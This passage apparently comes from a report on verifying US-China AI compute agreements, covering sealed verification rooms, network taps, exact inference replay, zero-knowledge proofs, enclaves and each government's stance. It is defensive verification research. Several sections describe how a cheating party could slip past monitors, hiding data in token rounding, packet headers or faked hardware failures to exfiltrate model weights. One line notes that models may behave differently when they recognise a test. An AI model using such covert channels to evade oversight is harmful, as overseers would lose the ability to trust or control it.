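6. The room holds at least three small clusters of machines, with different hardware, software and suppliers. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reassembles the messages, runs the model again and screens the result for violations.
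7. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves on another split fibre, and both states see the same message. When nothing is wrong, the message can be as short as the list of hashes that the Verifier asked about.

The Prover fails a check if it can't supply traffic that matches a hash, but a check can also end without a verdict. If the traffic matches but the model gives a different answer the second time, the Prover may have declared the wrong model or settings, or a machine may have broken, so the two sides investigate. If the clusters produce different results, nothing leaves the room and the discrepancy needs investigating.

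The Prover's records never leave its building, even in encrypted form, so the Verifier can't store them now and decrypt them once it can break the encryption. The Verifier can also revisit old hashes with new screening software, so a Prover that disguised a forbidden use of its model would have to guess what that software will detect years later.

### Splitters, one-way links and small trusted devices

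The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. Either side can examine a splitter under a microscope, and inspectors can also remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

A one-way link has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The Prover watches the link through splitters, and any backward light would be a sign of tampering.

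A split fibre lets the Prover read the bits that the Verifier's machine sends, but the machine could hide a message in the light's timing or wavelength. The Prover therefore adds a device that converts the signal to electricity and then to new light, which it sends at regular or random times. The Verifier has no reason to trust that device, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the Verifier's machine, which compares it with the original.

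Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for even one state to vouch for. Cankaya proposes putting a small trusted device in charge of each fast chip. The device gives the chip the inputs but not the answer the Prover claims to have obtained, then compares that answer with the chip's own result. This prevents a sabotaged chip from simply copying the Prover's answer. A false answer could still pass the check if someone had rigged the chip to make the same secret change as the Prover's servers, so the Verifier would want to choose the chips itself.

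The closest precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, an academic design in which a simple circuit repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any output through. The circuit's description is 3,543 lines long, short enough for formal verification.

### Keeping hidden results inside

Taps on a data centre's outer links are meant to stop the results of a secret job from getting out, though they can't stop the Prover from running the job inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed design for such a tap. A Prover could hide a message in packet header fields that the sender can fill more or less freely, such as port numbers, so the device overwrites these fields with random numbers to which both sides contributed. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule and in a fixed order, because the Prover controls every connection and could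 otherwise encode data in their order.

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If the Verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences when it repeats a calculation, the Prover can tip the choice between tokens that are almost equally likely, which hides about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the weights of a secret model with 405 billion parameters would leak in less than two days.

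At one kilobit a second, the same weights would take about 205 years to leak. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to keep leaks through radio waves and power lines below the kilobit range than to stop them altogether. Short messages would still get through. A Prover could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures and choosing when each answer breaks off. That is too little to steal a model but enough to report the result of a secret calculation.

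### Repeating a calculation exactly

If the second run reproduced every bit of the first, the Prover could no longer hide messages in rounding differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that inference can usually be reproduced this exactly without the settings that slow GPUs down.

He ran several models repeatedly on the same type of GPU with the same software, and the results were identical. They changed when he altered the number of requests the GPU handled together. The only real randomness came from "atomic" additions, which the chip performs in no fixed order, and he found these only in some of the software for models with compressed weights. Results matched between an H100 and an H200 but differed between an A100 and an H100.

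The Prover therefore has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among its chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch

Only the last of these changes during normal operation, and it adds one whole number to the log for each step.

The Verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces each of the GPU's rounding steps. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. In one attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate values for a text of 4,000 tokens. He also reproduced a complete pass through the model on an A100. The main failure was on the H100 with a text of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's software switched to a proprietary routine and 37.9% of the values in one operation differed. Running the H100 in confidential mode did not change the outcome. In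 principle, Chinese inspectors could check the work of an American GPU on a Chinese processor.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) separately reproduced GPU matrix multiplication on a CPU without losing precision, for both training and inference. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers throughout, which gives identical bits on CPUs and GPUs. A Prover would have to adopt that software for its everyday work, as with the whole-number models used in proofs.

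Imitating a GPU is slow, but the Verifier needs to repeat only a sample of the requests. Cankaya considers a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests of 6,000 tokens. Repeating 3,200 requests a day would take about 3.8×10^18 operations, which would keep three large server processors running all day. He would multiply that estimate by at least ten to allow for the imitation. The sample would have a 96% chance of exposing a Prover that misreported one request in a thousand.

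Rounding can even help reveal undeclared work. Suppose the Prover includes a secret request in a batch with eight declared ones. With nine requests, the GPU's software may add numbers in a different order, which would change the last digits of the declared answers. Those answers then wouldn't match when the Verifier reran only the eight declared requests. This doesn't always work, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give the same result. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses software for its V4 model that gives the same answer whatever the batch size, which would hide the extra request from this check. A treaty might have to forbid such software or rely on other evidence of how busy the chips were.

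The training run in the example would be harder to check. Its 16,384 chips exchange data constantly, so the monitored perimeter would have to enclose the whole cluster, or the taps would have to sample its much faster internal links. Cankaya tested only inference, and some backward-pass software uses atomic additions, which can make results vary between runs, although repeatable versions exist. If the run had 100,000 steps, a rack of 72 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about an hour and a half to repeat one step. The sealed room would probably have to repeat small parts of many steps, much as the sampled training proofs do.

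### Why zero-knowledge proofs are plan B

In Cankaya's design, proofs would replace the sealed room but not the taps. This would appeal to the Prover, because none of the Verifier's machines would ever handle its records. Cankaya still prioritizes the room because it can use existing hardware, whereas proofs take a lot of computation and the standard ones reveal the model's architecture.

Most proofs cover a whole-number approximation, so they also allow for the rounding differences that exact replay removes. A proof could in principle cover Cankaya's program for imitating a GPU, but he describes this as an open problem and doesn't know how much computation it would add. He thinks a single system that could efficiently prove the GPU's exact arithmetic and hide the architecture would make the room unnecessary.

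Proving speed is already a smaller obstacle than his draft suggests. He based his estimates on zkLLM, which would let one GPU make about 108 proofs a day. At FlashProve's batch rate, one H100 could make proofs for about 9,300 texts of 1,024 tokens a day. If all of them passed, the Verifier could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.03% of such texts broke the rule. The requirements for exact arithmetic and a hidden architecture are now harder to meet than the one for speed.

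### Other combinations

Adding a second device makes cheating harder if both perform the same check, since a cheat then has to defeat both. But if one collects the evidence and the other evaluates it, defeating either is enough. An added safeguard can also protect the Verifier while creating another way for the Prover's secrets to leak.

| Combination | To get a false verdict, the Prover must defeat | To steal secrets, the Verifier must defeat |
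|---|---|---|
| Sealed room with three clusters | The Verifier's cluster and the third party's, or only the taps | One barrier around the room |
| Jointly verified data centre | Either the centre or the devices that supply its evidence | Either one |
| Six layers | Every layer that covers the violation | Any one layer that handles secrets |
| Attested network cards and a proof | Only the cards | Only the cards |
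| Enclaves from rival vendors | Every enclave | Any one enclave, if it can send data out |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a jointly verified data centre that would do a similar job to Cankaya's room. But a flaw that both sides overlooked in a shared machine could corrupt the only verdict, while in his room a false verdict would also have to get past a cluster that the Verifier built.

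Baker and colleagues' six layers overlap much more. One layer uses security features inside the AI chips, another uses network taps, and a third uses sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If all six worked independently and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, they would all miss it only one time in 64. Real layers would probably be less complete, since power readings failed to detect large amounts of work. The human layers are valuable partly because a flaw in a chip wouldn't affect them.

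The quicker version of the training proof from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is very strong, but it depends on a weaker component, network cards that sign a record of the traffic. A Prover that extracted the cards' keys could sign a record that omitted a hidden run, and the proof would still be valid. If the Verifier's own tap replaced the cards, the Prover would need a way to check the tap's output, such as Cankaya's splitters.

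Enclaves from rival vendors make forgery harder but leaks easier, unless they too sit in a sealed room.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a version that doesn't require exact replay. All traffic passes through the Verifier's device, which commits to it in encrypted form. When challenged, the Prover must show that a permitted calculation predicts a chosen output well. The less predictable the output is, the more hidden information it could contain, so the test bounds how much could have been smuggled out instead of only returning a match or mismatch. A single cable that bypassed the device would defeat this scheme, as it would Cankaya's taps.

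### Guards, shared flaws and deadlock

The need for physical guarding is the most serious practical objection. Cankaya assumes that both sides continuously watch who enters each data centre, what equipment they touch, how the taps are wired, and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sounds. He also wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Existing filters that stop secrets from leaking through power lines are made in small numbers and largely assembled and tested by hand, so it would be hard to supply them to every large data centre.

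The sealed room needs even stricter protection, because the Verifier's machines inside it handle weights and customers' data. The room may be as small as three racks. If every data centre has one, the records can stay on site, but secrets could leak from more rooms. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but the Prover would have to send its records to them, which again creates the risk that someone could decrypt them later. Cankaya also leaves open how to power the room securely.

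Three clusters offer less protection if they share a weakness. A cheating Prover controls its own cluster, so detection depends on the other two. If each of those had an independent 5% chance of being vulnerable, both would be vulnerable one time in 400. An additional 1% chance of a flaw that affects both, for example from a shared software library or specification, would raise that to about one in 80. Cankaya wants the clusters to share as little code and design as possible, but they still have to produce identical answers.

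Because all the clusters must agree, any one of them can block a verdict. A Prover that expected to fail could make its own cluster disagree and blame a fault. Letting two out of three decide would remove this veto, but the Verifier and the third party could then release a message over the objection of the Prover's cluster. The Verifier could also use deliberate faults to extract information. If its cluster disagrees whenever it sees a particular kind of record, the Verifier learns one bit each time. The draft proposes an agreed limit on faults but doesn't settle what an investigation would involve, since that is partly a political question. It is also unclear how a machine could raise an alarm securely if the two sides' processors disagree.

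The design also does nothing to find data centres that the Prover never declared.

### What engineers have built

Nobody has demonstrated the complete system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months. So far its designers have run a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at full speed with a reprogrammed network switch, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a purpose-made circuit that is harder to tamper with.

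The engineering company Amodo Design is working on the closest thing to a prototype. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method that tolerates rounding differences, so it would not close the leak that exact replay is meant to close.

Amodo is also testing memory wipes, which could provide a second kind of evidence. The Verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no space left for a hidden model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks. Amodo's first attempt reportedly took about 24 hours for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

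Amodo has divided the tap-and-recomputation approach into 17 engineering tasks. According to *Fides*, an open-source project, Amodo rates only four of them as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. Fides has built software versions of several parts of this approach and tested them on simulated records. In one demonstration, a device hid a training step among ordinary requests. Random checks had about a 46% chance of catching it in each round, and more than 99% over ten rounds. Six of the tasks are entirely physical, including installing the taps and shielding the building, so software tests can't cover them.

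Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design, with add-on devices outside the AI chips and a verification cluster whose output is tightly limited. The start-up Lucid Computing has begun testing verification methods against deliberate attacks on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

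## Which method the United States and China would each accept

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company sold to Chinese customers. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and unnamed American experts' statements that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator's notice described no specific flaw in the H20. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

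In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for AI chips subject to export restrictions, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern". The same month, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might be able to control chips through hidden functions, and suggested using Chinese chips for the most confidential posts.

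A summons carries no penalty, but a formal security review can follow. In 2023 the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review within two months, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. A treaty enclave would report what a state's AI systems had computed, which is far more sensitive than the location of its chips.

### The dispute by late 2026

In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued against building controls into chips. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages encrypted with it. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Nvidia distinguished controls wired into a chip from optional software that the owner runs knowingly. By that standard, Nvidia could accept a treaty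 attestation, because the Prover has to request it. It would presumably object to metering hardware that stops a chip after a licensed number of operations.

By late 2026 Nvidia had moved closer to the lawmakers' position. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the act's tracking measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

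On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which had been optional for them. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

Three days later, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, which committee members want to include in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was part of the negotiations over that bill.

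On 16 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, because it saw a high risk of the chips ending up in China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called this economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

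### Who bears the risk of a foreign chip

Under a mutual treaty, each state would be both Prover and Verifier. It would fear leaking its secrets as Prover and receiving a forged verdict as Verifier. With an enclave, which of these fears is serious depends largely on where the chip comes from.

| Chip that signs the verdict | China is the Prover | The United States is the Prover |
|---|---|---|
| US-designed | China fears a leak | China fears a forgery |
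| Chinese-designed | The United States fears a forgery | The United States fears a leak |

In each row, the state that did not design the chip bears most of the risk in both roles. China would therefore have reason to refuse Nvidia enclaves at home and to doubt them abroad, even though an American negotiator might think it generous to offer China the same enclaves that American companies use.

The H20 dispute suggests that if a US-designed chip signed verdicts in China, Chinese officials would worry about a remote shutdown as well as a leak. Disconnecting the checking server from every network would greatly reduce both risks, because sending out a location signal and receiving a shutdown command both require a connection. A hidden timer could still disable the server, but the training cluster would keep running. American inspectors would also have to prevent the Prover from extracting the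 chip's key.

If the same chip signs verdicts in the United States, China has to consider whether the U.S. government could make Nvidia certify a false one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". He was discussing the country's approach to the AI race and export controls, and nothing in his testimony suggests that Nvidia would forge a signature, but the testimony would do little to reassure a Chinese inspector who already suspected that the company might.

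A Chinese-designed chip would put American inspectors in the same position. There is less direct evidence of how US officials would respond. The defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July 2026 would stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made silicon-carbide chips and push allies to keep Chinese chips out of their military supply chains, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Silicon-carbide chips are not AI processors, and the measure's sponsor was mainly worried about China's control of their supply. Even so, lawmakers who want Chinese chips out of American weapons seem unlikely to rely on one to verify China's compliance.

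The two states could also exchange chips, so that a US-designed chip signs verdicts on China's compliance and a Chinese-designed chip signs verdicts on US compliance. Each Verifier would then rely on a vendor in its own country. Either chip might leak the Prover's data, but a leak is easier to limit than a forgery. An exchange is therefore the safest way to use enclaves from a single vendor on each side.

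Trusted hardware would be politically hard for both governments to accept. Each would have to let its rival's processor handle its most secret records, and both would need to guard the chip so that the host couldn't open it. The treaty would also need an exemption from export controls, because it can't depend on inspection equipment that one party may stop supplying. In April 2025 the United States banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision within months.

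### Four methods and two fears

The other methods depend less on a chip's origin, though it can matter again where a device supplies the evidence.

| Method | Can the Prover's secrets leak? | Can the Prover forge a verdict? | Where the vendor's country matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Yes, if the chip hides data in its reports | Yes, with help from the vendor or by extracting a key | In the chip that signs the verdict |
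| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof hides the records but may reveal the model's architecture | Not by breaking a sound proof, but it could invent the records | In the device that links the records to real machines |
| Multiparty computation | The inputs stay hidden, but the verdict may reveal something about them | It could enter a false total | In any meter that signs the totals |
| Cross-checked machines | Yes, if the Verifier's machines can send data out of the sealed room | It would have to fool the Verifier's machines or the taps | Each side supplies its own machines but must admit its rival's |

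On this analysis, China has more to gain from proofs than the United States, as long as American companies make the leading enclaves. A Chinese Verifier could check an American proof without relying on Nvidia, and a Chinese Prover could produce one on Chinese chips. The United States would gain less because it has fewer doubts about American enclaves, but it would still need a method that China accepted.

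The choice of network tap could revive the H20 dispute. If Nvidia network cards recorded the traffic of an American training run, China would again have to rely on Nvidia for the evidence. If the United States supplied the taps for Chinese data centres, Chinese regulators would have to let an American device read data on cables that carry model weights. They might still accept a tap more easily than an H20, because a tap does one simple job and the Prover can watch everything it sends.

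The United States and China should both be able to accept multiparty computation, since each can write its own software and run it on its own machines. It is the natural choice for a rule on their combined computing, but it is far too slow to test a large model.

Cross-checked machines meet both Verifiers' main demand, to repeat the work on equipment they trust. This method also needs the most political goodwill. Putting an American cluster in a Chinese data centre could mean exporting AI chips to China, even if only a rack of them. The Verifier could avoid this by bringing ordinary server processors that imitate a GPU's arithmetic, as in Cankaya's tests. The United States would also have to accept Chinese machines in its own data centres, and getting Congress to agree might be harder than solving the engineering problems.

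### What the two governments have said

The two governments' separate accounts of their AI talks in 2026 were much more general. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an AI dialogue that came out of the two presidents' Beijing summit in May. China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, but the United States had not issued a matching statement at that point. Asia Society expected disputes over access and verification to make the talks fragile.

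By September, before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, US officials had also proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The US account of the summit included an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, while the Chinese account referred to continued dialogue and keeping AI under human control. Lonergan notes that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures.

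In November the presidents met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side explained how this would work. The rule would be very difficult to verify with any of the methods in the table. An enclave or a proof could show which model produced a recommendation, but not whether an officer considered it before giving an order.

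None of these statements commits either government to a verification method. The closest they come to an official preference is in their dispute over exports, where the United States wants chips that can show their location and China treats that ability as a security risk. China might object to all tracking, or only to tracking that the United States imposes on others. A treaty that tracked both countries' chips would test which objection China holds.

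### What researchers have proposed

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, go further than the officials by proposing an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Unlike the Chip Security Act, the agreement would apply to American chips as well as Chinese ones, but it would still require China to accept tracking.

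On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by twelve authors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. They divide the ways of checking them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and call the three complementary. A group with members from both countries has therefore treated proofs as one part of a system, not a replacement for the other methods. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They say that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding acceptable ones will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. The paper is not an official position of either government.

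Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more enthusiastic about cryptography. Dong (2026) writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. According to Dong, safety tests built around American companies' closed models look to Beijing inseparable from those companies' interests, and Washington takes little comfort from a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong would start by building tools that reduce the need for trust, and thinks the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating has the order backwards.

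The claim about cryptography is right for some tasks, such as proving which committed model gave an answer, but too strong for a whole training run, because nobody has yet built a proof of one for a large model. Dong acknowledges that the benchmarks, tools and rules are far from settled. The article also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so verification would have to be continuous and jointly designed. Even then, the two countries would argue about where to set the limits and who should supply the test data.

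Engineers are waiting for governments to say what they want to verify. Amodo lists possible claims, such as that a cluster is only running finished models, not training new ones, and asks companies and governments which matter most. It reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

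### Whether officials would trust a proof

The political argument for proofs is that neither state has to use its rival's equipment to check them. Chinese scientists could write their own checking software from a public specification and run it in Beijing on Chinese processors. American scientists could do the same in Washington, and so could any ally that received the proof. A state that had written its own software would still have it if an export ban cut off its supply of chips.

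Separate checkers don't help if the shared circuit is faulty. With proofs, the two governments would have much less to negotiate about hardware, but they would still have to agree on the wording of the rule and on a physical device to show that the records are real.

Officials may nevertheless prefer safeguards they can see. A minister can visit a guarded room and understand what its locks and cameras are for, but few ministers could follow a sumcheck proof. Most would have to rely on cryptographers, who disagreed in 2025 about how dangerous a new attack on proof systems was. In December 2026 most cryptographers could not say which algorithms the newly announced weaknesses affected. A president who accused a rival of cheating because a proof had failed would also have to convince allies and the public.

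AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for familiar methods. Inspectors would work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them about their projects and examine the hardware by hand. According to the article, many such simple checks would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

American lawmakers have shown a similar preference on chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose from a short list of checks, including site inspections, declarations by companies and location signals. This is only weak evidence of what the United States would accept in a treaty, because the bill is meant to find chips, which a proof about committed records can't do.

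Familiar methods can also have obvious gaps. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. A company that knew when the auditors were coming could move the evidence before they arrived.

Those who prefer hardware also assume that inspecting a device can settle disputes about it. Chinese regulators could obtain as many H20s as they wanted, yet they asked Nvidia for explanations and documents. They may have had other motives, since the two countries were then in trade talks. But a laboratory would struggle to show that such a complicated chip has no backdoor, so officials would have to rely on experts for hardware too. Only a few laboratories can examine an advanced chip, whereas any competent cryptographer can study a published proof system.

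Governments have previously accepted technical evidence that few of their politicians could interpret. Dong cites the seismic monitoring of nuclear tests during the Cold War. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo offers as a model, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

For AI, each state could give the other a proof system and challenge it to get training records that both knew to be false judged "compliant". Officials could assess the result without following the mathematics by counting how many false records passed. Neither side would have to risk secrets, because they could use a published model such as the one in the training example.
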